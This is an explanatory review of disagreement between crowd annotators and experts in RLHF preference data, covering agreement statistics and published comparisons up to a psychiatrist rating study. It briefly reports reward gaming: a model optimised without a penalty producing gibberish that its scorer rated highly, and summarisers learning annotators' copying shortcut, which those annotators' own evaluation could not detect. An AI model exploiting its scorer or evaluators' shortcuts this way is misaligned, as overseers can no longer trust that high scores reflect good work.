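# Disagreement between crowd annotators and experts in RLHF preference data, and its effect on the values of aligned models

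## How preference data is made and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce answers that people prefer. Annotators supply the preferences by reading two or more answers to the same request and recording which one is better. Developers rely on these judgments because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

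Annotators often disagree with one another, with subject experts, and with staff at the companies that hire them. Training still combines all their labels into a single model, which everyone then uses. Whether the disagreement is a defect to remove or information to keep depends on its cause. An annotator may have made a mistake, may have had no opinion and picked an answer to finish the task, or may hold different values from other annotators.

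### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing at least a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator preferred (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*).

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which OpenAI researchers trained models to shorten Reddit posts, gives an example of a pair of summaries that annotators compared. In the original post, a woman planning her wedding wrote that her mother had left when she was 14. She feared that she would cry while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, who was coming to help. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. In Summary A, she doubted whether to try on dresses, which she never says in the post, and whether the bridal party could get things done. Summary B included only her fear of crying and giving offence,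 which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers had told them that there were no hard and fast rules for weighing qualities such as accuracy and coverage against each other. The researchers picked this pair as a difficult case, out of ten that had divided their annotators, so it is not typical of the dataset.

Few pairs receive seven labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that, because of cost, a single contractor labelled most comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If only one of the seven annotators, chosen at random, had labelled the wedding post, the dataset would have contained either "A is better" or "B is better", with no record of the disagreement.

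Training then runs in three phases, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as the usual pipeline:

1. The developer takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers.
2. This model writes pairs of answers, annotators label them, and the developer trains a reward model on the labels. The reward model is a second network, often a copy of the first with a new final layer, and its output is a single number for each answer.
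3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores rise.

In the third phase, the reward model scores the answers in place of the annotators, so whatever it learned from their labels, including their disagreements, guides the training. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are only reliable for text similar to what the annotators saw. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a model trained without this penalty against an automatic scorer for cheerful writing produced gibberish that the scorer rated 99.97% positive.

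To turn labels into scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A. The exponential function is written exp, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that an answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a chance of about 73%, and one that scores two points higher has a chance of about 88%. Shen and colleagues express the same relation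 by setting the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred equal to r(x, A) − r(x, B). During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded labels as closely as possible.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training makes the model more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but replaces the reward model's scores with the language model's own probabilities, measured against those of the starting model.

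### Who the annotators are

Some developers recruit crowd annotators from general labour platforms. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for its early models. The company invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. It looked closely only at the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. It did not select workers for agreement with the researchers, and it mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that a diverse set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

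OpenAI screened its annotators more heavily. For InstructGPT, it hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and Ouyang and colleagues compared both sets of labels with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The cutoff for agreement with the researchers was around 75%, but they applied it loosely and used their judgement to make the final choice. Once hired, the contractors followed written instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

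The screened contractors in this project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, which had taken no test, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though one might expect screening to increase agreement.

Developers also hire credentialed specialists, such as physicians, lawyers, mathematicians and programmers, for questions that a layperson cannot judge. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, so a general pool leaves gaps in these subjects. Much less is public about how companies use specialists. Lambert reports that buyers must book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks in advance. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Outsiders also do not know, he writes, how much of the preference data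 behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems. The detailed accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI describe practice as of 2022.

### Two meanings of "expert"

Papers often judge annotators by their agreement with "experts", but they use the word for different people. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists "expert-annotator agreement" as a standard criterion for screening annotators, but doesn't define "expert". Under this criterion, a developer keeps only the annotators who agree closely with experts. OpenAI's own researchers filled this role for InstructGPT. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study of how well language models can replace human judges, the "expert-level" annotators were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than average crowd workers.

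A domain expert has a credential or professional practice in the prompt's subject, like a psychiatrist who judges answers about medication. An annotator who disagrees with the psychiatrist probably lacks some knowledge or departs from a professional norm. A developer's reference rater is a researcher or policy specialist at the company whose reading of the guidelines serves as the standard. An annotator who disagrees with this rater has departed from the company's guidelines but may not be mistaken about anything else.

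An example from Bai and colleagues shows the difference between checking facts and judging which answer is better. A user asks how the US presidential election works. In one answer, the assistant apologises, admits that it does not know, and suggests a Google search. The other answer explains the Electoral College over several paragraphs, but gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the true figures are 538 and 270. Anthropic's researchers labelled the first answer as better because they prioritised honesty. A political scientist could spot both errors and still prefer the second answer, because knowledge of elections does not settle whether an honest but useless answer is better than a mostly informative one with wrong numbers.

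Guidelines also change within a single project. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data for InstructGPT, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. A label that followed the guidelines in the first period could deviate from them in the second, even if the annotator, their knowledge and the pair of answers stayed the same. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model is aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the contractors, because the researchers wrote the instructions and ruled on the borderline cases.

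### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes that credit:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but kept his or her own proportions of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. The most common verbal scale comes from the biostatisticians Landis and Koch, who proposed it in 1977 and admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. It calls values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and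 anything higher almost perfect.

Kappa depends on how evenly the raters use the labels. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of answers as safe and 10% as unsafe. They would agree on 82% of the answers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. This problem affects safety flags but mostly doesn't affect preference pairs, because the interface can show the two answers in random order, and each position then wins about half the time.

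Krippendorff's alpha, developed by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item and D_e is the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled at random among all the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits datasets in which each annotator labels only a small share of the items. For numerical ratings, it can also count 7 versus 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 versus 8. Krippendorff recommends relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

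The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical ratings. It is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from some raters being harsher than others or from remaining error. Two sets of thresholds are widely used. Cicchetti, writing on psychological assessment in 1994, called values below 0.40 poor and values of 0.75 or more excellent. Koo and Li, in a 2016 guide for medical researchers, set those thresholds at 0.50 and 0.90. An ICC of 0.80 is therefore excellent by the first convention but only good by the second. Readers also need to know whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several, because averaging raises the figure without making any individual rater more reliable. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.30, the average of five such raters has an ICC of about 0.68.

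Whether an agreement score counts as adequate can depend on the scale used to interpret it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how far AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions. In the study, 468 workers from the survey platform Prolific rated 900 assistant responses. Comparing each worker's scores with the average of the other workers' scores gave a mean alpha of 0.320. A language model acting as judge reached 0.583 against the average human score, which the paper describes as moderate agreement. That description fits Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, but by Krippendorff's own standard for alpha, 0.583 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

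### Why published rates are hard to compare

The same agreement percentage can mean very different things in two studies, partly because chance agreement falls as options are added and partly because studies handle ties differently. The InstructGPT interface encouraged contractors to mark answers of similar quality as tied. Lambert contrasts five-point scales, which have a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which has none. Anthropic recorded how strong each preference was, discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and treated the rest as equally strong.

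The table below applies Cohen's formula to four published rates, on the simplifying assumption that raters use all the options equally often.

| Source and raters | Choice | Chance | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*: authors with one another, on summaries | Best of four | 25% | 61% | 0.48 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*: annotators with one another | A, B or tie | 33% | 63% | 0.45 |
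| The same annotators, without ties | A or B | 50% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Bai and colleagues: researchers with crowd annotators | A or B | 50% | 63% | 0.26 |

The first, second and fourth raw figures are nearly equal, but the fourth represents little more than half as much agreement beyond chance as the other two. The second and third rows describe the same people and experiment. Leaving out ties reduced the number of votes from 721 to 479 and raised raw agreement by 18 points, because it also removed the doubtful cases.

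Rating scales have their own problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* first collected scores from 1 to 10 but later abandoned them. Two good annotators would often put the answers in much the same order but use different parts of the scale, so their raw agreement looked poor. Scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, which let careless workers pass the quality checks with simple strategies. Annotators also shifted their standards as the model changed during training. Comparisons avoid most of these problems but record less about each answer.

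Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are to judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two models being compared widened. The same annotators will agree less on pairs of answers from one good model than on pairs that set a good model's answer against a bad model's. Published figures also sometimes contain errors. The main text of the 2019 fine-tuning paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which its authors agreed with hired annotators on two tasks. An appendix table gives those two numbers as the agreement among the annotators, and puts agreement between authors and annotators at 44% and 38%.

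### What 63% agreement can mean

The figure in the last row of the table comes from about 320 preference pairs that Anthropic's researchers labelled alongside their crowd annotators. With balanced labels, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, which is fair on Landis and Koch's scale. The sample is small, so even if the pairs were a random draw, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and kappa could lie between about 0.15 and 0.37. Bai and colleagues suspected that this subsample was poor.

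Suppose first that every pair has a right answer that both raters would accept if they saw it, and that each rater finds it with probability q, making errors independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.63 gives a q of about 0.755, so each rater, including the researcher, is right about three times in four. A company that instead treats its researcher as infallible will conclude from the same figure that the crowd annotator is right only 63% of the time.

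Now suppose that both raters apply their own standards without error, but those standards favor different responses on 37% of the pairs. One rater might put accuracy first and the other coverage, as the annotators of the wedding post may have done. Raw agreement and kappa are again 63% and 0.26.

Two raters can also agree 63% of the time when they have no opinion on most pairs. If they share a clear view on 26% of the pairs and pick at random on the other 74%, they will agree on all of the first group and about half of the second, which is 26% + 37% = 63% of all pairs.

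We cannot distinguish these cases from an agreement rate alone, and they call for different remedies. In the first case, extra labels help, because the majority vote of three such raters is right about 85% of the time, against 75.5% for one. In the second, a majority vote records which outlook is more common in the annotator pool, and hiring different people could reverse it. In the third, extra labels only add noise on the 74% of comparisons labeled at random.

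Having the same raters label the same pairs again some weeks later can help narrow the possibilities. A rater with firm values will repeat nearly every choice, whereas a rater who makes fresh errors at the rate above, or the rater who partly guesses, will match their own earlier labels only 63% of the time. Relabelling can't distinguish a value from a fixed misconception, such as a false belief about the safe dose of a drug, so someone who knows the subject also has to check the answers. A dataset in which one person labelled each pair once supports neither test.

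## Comparisons of crowd annotators with experts

Researchers can compare crowd annotators with experts by having both groups label the same items and counting how often their labels match. Published agreement rates range from 38% to 88%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the number of options, how ties are treated, and who counts as an expert. In most comparisons, the expert was a researcher at the company or university that ran the study, so the rate measures how closely annotators followed that researcher's standard rather than how much they knew about the subject.

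### Developers' researchers as the standard

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* includes an early comparison of crowd annotators with the paper's authors. Annotators from Scale AI chose the most positive of four continuations of a book excerpt in one task, and the best of four summaries of a Reddit post in another. The authors had sent Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves. The authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with Scale's annotators only 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task and on which of the paper's two conflicting sets of figures is correct. Guessing would give 25%. After correction for chance, agreement is about 0.47 among the authors and 0.17 to 0.28 between the authors and the annotators.

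Disagreement between annotators and researchers can affect what a model learns. In the summarisation experiments, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and annotators preferred the results even to human-written summaries. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Scale's annotators also evaluated the finished models, a practice the researchers called "perilous". A model that has learned the annotators' shortcuts will do well with the same annotators, so their evaluation cannot reveal that they and the researchers want different things.

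OpenAI supervised its annotators much more closely in its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers trained the contractors in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The contractors agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Corrected for chance in a choice between two summaries, those rates are 0.54 and 0.46. The researchers' agreement with one another was almost the same as in 2019, but the annotators' agreement with them had at least nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different texts and models. It still suggests that much of the 2019 gap arose because annotators had not learned the researchers' standard, since the researchers found the task about equally hard both times.

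It may seem odd that contractors agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with one another. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that one rater finds it with probability q₁ and the other with probability q₂, and that they make errors independently. Their agreement rate p then satisfies

2p − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

If two researchers agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. A contractor who agrees with such a researcher 77% of the time must be right about 90% of the time. But the margins of error are about four points for the researchers' 73% and two for the contractors' 77%, so the two groups may also be equally accurate. Either way, these figures give no reason to treat the researcher's label as correct whenever a researcher and a contractor disagree.

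The similar rates that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT describe contractors' agreement with one another, not with the researchers.

Anthropic gave its crowd annotators little direction, and its agreement rate of 63% (0.26 after correction for chance) falls within the range of OpenAI's 2019 figures. Across these three projects, agreement was highest where the developer worked hardest to teach annotators its standard. This pattern comes from only three projects with different tasks, and the effect has not been tested. It still affects how to interpret a high agreement rate, because contractors who learn to choose as the researchers would pass on the researchers' priorities and blind spots to the model.

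### Votes on public benchmarks

MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for comparing chatbots, comes with votes from the benchmark's own authors and from annotators they recruited, who were mostly graduate students. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, separated the two groups' votes and found 292 cases in which both groups had judged the same pair of answers. In 246 of them, each group was unanimous, so Jha did not have to choose a rule for breaking ties within a group.

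The two groups gave different labels in 30.5% of these 246 cases. They picked opposite winners in 8.5%, and in the other 22% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Disagreement could well be higher in a comparison that used less selected annotators and all the pairs, because neither group was a general crowd and cases where one group is unanimous are probably easier than average.

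Despite the disagreement, the authors' votes and the recruits' votes produced the same benchmark ranking of the six models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 1.00. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that they put in the same order and in opposite orders. Six models form only 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau to 0.87. Jha's confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1.00, so the data are compatible with as many as two swaps. The models also ranged widely in quality, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, which made it easier for individual disagreements to cancel out.

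Reward models don't benefit from this cancelling in the same way, because they learn from the label on each pair. If two groups choose different answers on particular kinds of question, training can pick up the difference even when both groups rank the models identically. Jha offers this last step as a conjecture and did not train reward models on the two sets of votes.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) compares votes from members of the public with the judgments of more careful evaluators. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type in any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers sampled these votes and asked evaluators to judge the same answers without knowing which models had written them. The evaluators checked facts with a search engine and spent several minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the visitors about 72% to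 83% of the time, depending on the evaluator and the two models. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors, and some of it to requests with no single best answer.

The visitors had written the requests and knew what they wanted, which gave them one advantage over the evaluators. An evaluator can find a false date that the visitor missed, but has to guess whether the visitor wanted a short answer or a thorough one.

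### Trained and untrained annotators at Baichuan

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, describe a test of two annotator groups at the Chinese company Baichuan AI. The test used 209 prompts from an internal dataset, on subjects including general knowledge, logical reasoning, tables and mathematics. Baichuan2-13B, one of the company's models, generated two responses to each prompt. Annotators rated the first response as better than, the same as or worse than the second.

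The "expert group" consisted of highly educated employees who had gone through several rounds of annotation training. The company hired the "external group" from the general public. The main text calls the expert group "domain experts", but the appendix describes only their education and annotation training, not qualifications in the subjects of the prompts, so "expert" here means someone who is good at annotating.

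The two groups gave the same label on 70% of the pairs and preferred opposite responses on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not. MT-Bench shows a similar pattern, with many more disagreements about whether one answer was better than about which one it was.

When Yan and colleagues counted only the labels "better" and "worse", agreement rose to 77% and contradictions to 6.5%. These add up to 83.5%, so the count must still include pairs that one group marked as the same. Without those pairs, the two groups chose the same winner about 92% of the time (77 out of 83.5). A reader could therefore describe the same labels as 70%, 77% or 92% agreement.

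How a developer handles ties affects how much of this disagreement reaches the model. Suppose Baichuan had made everyone pick a winner, and groups that saw no difference had picked at random. About half of the 25.5% of pairs that only one group had marked as the same would have become contradictions. This would have raised the share of contradictory pairs from 4.5% to about 17%, even before counting the pairs that both groups had marked as the same. Many of the opposing labels in a dataset without ties may therefore come from people who had no preference.

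Yan and colleagues also compared both groups with an AI rater that relied mainly on GPT-4. This second test used only 85 pairs, which staff selected with a focus on cases where the two human groups disagreed. The AI rater matched the trained employees on 64% of these pairs and the external annotators on 44%. On 9%, the employees differed from both the AI rater and the external annotators.

The main text compares the 64% with the 70% from the first test and presents the difference as a drop in agreement when AI replaces human annotators. The two percentages cannot support that conclusion because they come from different pairs, and the second set was meant to be contentious. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile with how the staff chose the pairs. The AI rater differed from the trained employees on 36% of the pairs. The employees differed from both other raters on only 9%, so they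 must have agreed with the public on the other 27%. All three must have agreed on at least a further 35%. The two human groups therefore agreed on at least 62% of a sample that was supposed to concentrate on their disagreements. Comparing the raters within this sample is safer, and there the AI rater agreed with the employees more often than with the public.

### MultiPref's two pairs of annotators

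The agreement rate between crowd annotators and experts means little without the agreement rates within each group. For example, the experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed with one another on only 71.4% of pairs of research reports. A crowd annotator who agreed with individual experts on 70% of pairs would have agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with one another.

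In MultiPref, a public preference dataset, experts and crowdworkers labeled the same pairs of responses, so their preferences can be compared directly. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), the dataset contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain and two from ordinary crowdworkers, out of 227 annotators in total. Each annotator recorded an overall preference, marked it as clear or slight, and gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

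With two expert labels and two crowdworker labels on each pair, an analyst can compare experts with each other, crowdworkers with each other, and experts with crowdworkers. If agreement is equally high in all three comparisons, the experts' degree makes little difference to which response annotators prefer. If experts agree with one another but not with the crowdworkers, the two groups apply different knowledge or standards. The separate ratings help distinguish these explanations, since a gap in truthfulness ratings suggests different knowledge, while a gap in overall preference with equal truthfulness ratings suggests different standards. But when the two experts disagree, there is no majority between them, so the analyst has to drop the pair, count it as a tie or choose a label by some arbitrary rule.

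MultiPref's experts fit the definition of a domain expert, but a graduate degree is a broad qualification. It doesn't show that a biologist knows the organism in the prompt, or that someone with a law degree has practised law.

Researchers who train models on the dataset can easily lose the distinction between the groups. To imitate ordinary RLHF data, Kaufmann and colleagues drew one of the four labels at random for each training pair, so about half came from experts and half from crowdworkers. They tested the models against the dataset's official label, which is the majority vote of all four annotators. They also left out ties, which made up 26% of the individual labels. These choices suited their aim of teaching reward models how strong a preference is, but the resulting models learn a blend of the two groups' preferences, and testing against the official label cannot show which group's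 preferences they match more closely.

### A domain expert and a crowd majority

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared crowd annotators with a domain expert on hate speech. They collected comments from the official TikTok accounts of six major German political parties and recruited eight German speakers through Prolific to label them. Six passed a qualification test. The annotators answered yes or no to whether each comment referred to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or calls for deportation. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes.

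A domain expert labelled 120 comments from the evaluation set without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the comments (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The average kappa was 0.65 between the expert and individual annotators, and 0.47 between pairs of annotators.

The expert therefore agreed with the typical annotator more than the annotators agreed with one another. If errors are independent, this is expected whenever the expert makes fewer mistakes than the crowd and both are aiming at the same answer. If the labels had been evenly balanced, the two kappas would fit annotators who are each right about 84% of the time and an expert who is right about 97% of the time. If the crowd had a different idea of hostility from the expert's, the annotators would agree with one another more than with the expert.

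The evidence is thin. A sample of 120 comments gives the 88.3% a margin of error of about six points either way, and with only one expert it is impossible to tell which judgments are professional and which are personal. The annotators also labelled comments against a definition, which settles many cases that would be left open if they were choosing the better of two answers.

### Why a majority agrees with an expert more often

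The gap between 0.65 and 0.73 in the German study comes from combining labels. Annotators who make mistakes independently tend to make them on different items, so a majority vote corrects them.

If each annotator is right 75.5% of the time, as in the first explanation of Anthropic's 63%, the majority vote of three annotators is right about 85% of the time, and that of five about 90%. An expert who is always right would agree with the majority vote at those rates, even though each annotator is still right only 75.5% of the time.

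The rate is even higher on unanimous items. If three annotators are each right 75.5% of the time and make mistakes independently, they all give the same label on about 45% of items, and that label is right about 97% of the time because all three are rarely wrong on the same item. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 75.5% of the time, the same as a single annotator. The whole advantage of a three-person vote therefore comes from the items on which all three agree. A study that reports expert agreement only for unanimous items has selected items on which almost any competent rater would agree.

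Voting has the opposite effect when most of the annotator pool favours a different answer from the expert's. If 60% of the pool prefers a confident answer to a medical question and 40% sides with a physician who prefers a cautious one, a single annotator agrees with the physician 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Adding annotators makes the dataset reflect the pool's preference more faithfully, whether that preference is a shared mistake or a considered value. Higher average agreement with the expert under majority voting, as in the German study, means that most of the crowd shared the expert's view on most items, but it can hide a minority of items on which the crowd consistently disagreed with the expert.

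For RLHF, expert agreement with a single annotator is often the more relevant figure, because many preference pairs have only one label. In the German study, Hakimi and colleagues used the expert to check the majority labels in their evaluation set of 1,200 comments, but each of the 3,800 training comments had a label from only one annotator. The 88.3% therefore describes the quality of their evaluation set rather than their training data.

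### Disagreement that comes from the question

Some disagreement between crowds and experts comes from the instructions. Hakimi and colleagues first ran a pilot in which annotators judged hostility with a single question. Agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.175. They then split the question into two, and in a later pilot Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49. The two statistics are not identical, but the gap is large.

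Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar effect in political science. They took classification tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a speech contains moral rhetoric, and wrote instructions for each. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them. They also had 165 crowd workers each label 20 of the same texts for a single task. Half of the 20 were texts on which 13 language models had agreed most, and half were texts on which they had agreed least.

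The crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students less than the students agreed with one another, on both the more reliable and the less reliable tasks. The paper predicted this on the grounds that crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention. But the crowd workers also disagreed more with one another on the texts that had divided the students. Inattention alone would spread mistakes fairly evenly over the texts, so this second result suggests that some texts are ambiguous for everyone.

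In one task, the students agreed poorly on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, with an alpha of about 0.27. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha rose to about 0.64 when the same three people labelled the same texts again. They had already seen the texts once, which may have helped, but their knowledge of political science had hardly changed.

The students were not specialists in all 14 subjects. For two of the tasks, the authors asked scholars with relevant expertise to label some of the texts. They found no systematic sign that the students, who worked from written instructions, disagreed with these specialists more than with one another.

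Preference labelling usually resembles the single question in the German pilot. An annotator who chooses the better of two answers has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and safety at once, often with no rule for trading one against another. Clearer instructions would probably raise agreement between crowds and experts here too, but partly because the people writing them would decide in advance which values should take priority.

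### The rates by kind of expert

| Comparison | Kind of expert | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sentiment | Developer's researchers | Best of four | 38% or 44% |
| The same project, summaries | Developer's researchers | Best of four | 46% or 38% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Developer's researchers | A or B | About 77% |
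| Bai and colleagues, about 320 pairs | Developer's researchers | A or B | 63% |
| Jha, 246 MT-Bench cases | Benchmark's authors, compared with recruits who were mostly graduate students | A, B or tie | 69.5% |
| Chiang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena votes | Evaluators who checked facts | Vote between two answers | About 72% to 83% |
| Yan and colleagues, 209 pairs | Trained in-house annotators | Better, same or worse | 70%, or 77% for better and worse only |
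| Hakimi and colleagues, 120 comments | One domain expert | Hostile or not | 88.3% with the crowd majority |
| Nakamura and colleagues, 14 tasks | Doctoral students in political science | Yes or no | Lower than the students with one another |

Only one row of the table concerns a domain expert in the strict sense, and that person labelled comments. The doctoral students come close, but they also worked outside their specialities and did not judge model answers. In every row about model answers, the "expert" was a developer's researcher, a benchmark's author, a trained annotator or someone with a search engine. None of these rates measures how often a crowd annotator would prefer the same answer as a physician on a medical question, or as a lawyer on a legal one. The highest rate in the table is the only one that measures agreement with a crowd majority on a defined category, so it is not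 evidence that crowds agree with domain experts more than with developers' staff.

Authors often serve as the experts in their own studies. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), five crowd annotators and three experts labelled 498 discussion threads, and the experts were the paper's authors. The experts trained together and settled their final labels through discussion and a majority vote, while the crowd's labels were combined by vote without discussion. Discussion can remove disagreements that a vote alone would leave visible, so experts in such a study may appear to agree more than they would have if each had worked alone.

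How developers and researchers publish their data also limits these comparisons. Jha tried to compare annotator groups in two more public datasets but could not in either. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains combined scores for each response, with no record of who gave them. Comparing a crowd with a profession requires several labels on the same pair, each linked to the annotator's qualifications.

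## How far experts agree with one another

Crowd annotators can only depart from an expert standard if experts share one. Most comparisons of crowds with experts rely on one expert or one small team, so they cannot show whether other experts would have chosen the same labels. Studies in which several experts judge the same AI responses are mostly about medicine and mental health. Agreement in these studies ranges from almost none to near unanimity, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions experts were asked and the statistics used to measure agreement.

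### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate the same 360 responses, which GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to 90 prompts each. The researchers wrote the prompts about ten risks, such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and continued substance use, and varied the clinical severity and how openly the user described the problem. For example, one user with a drinking problem hints that his after-work routine has become more elaborate, while another says outright that he is drinking far more than before.

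The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written which response, and scored each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. The table shows the reliability of a single rater, written ICC(2,1), along with Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score.

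| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
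| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are poor by Cicchetti's thresholds. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is fair at best. The alpha for boundaries is below zero, which means that the psychiatrists' scores for the same response differed more than scores drawn at random from the whole set would.

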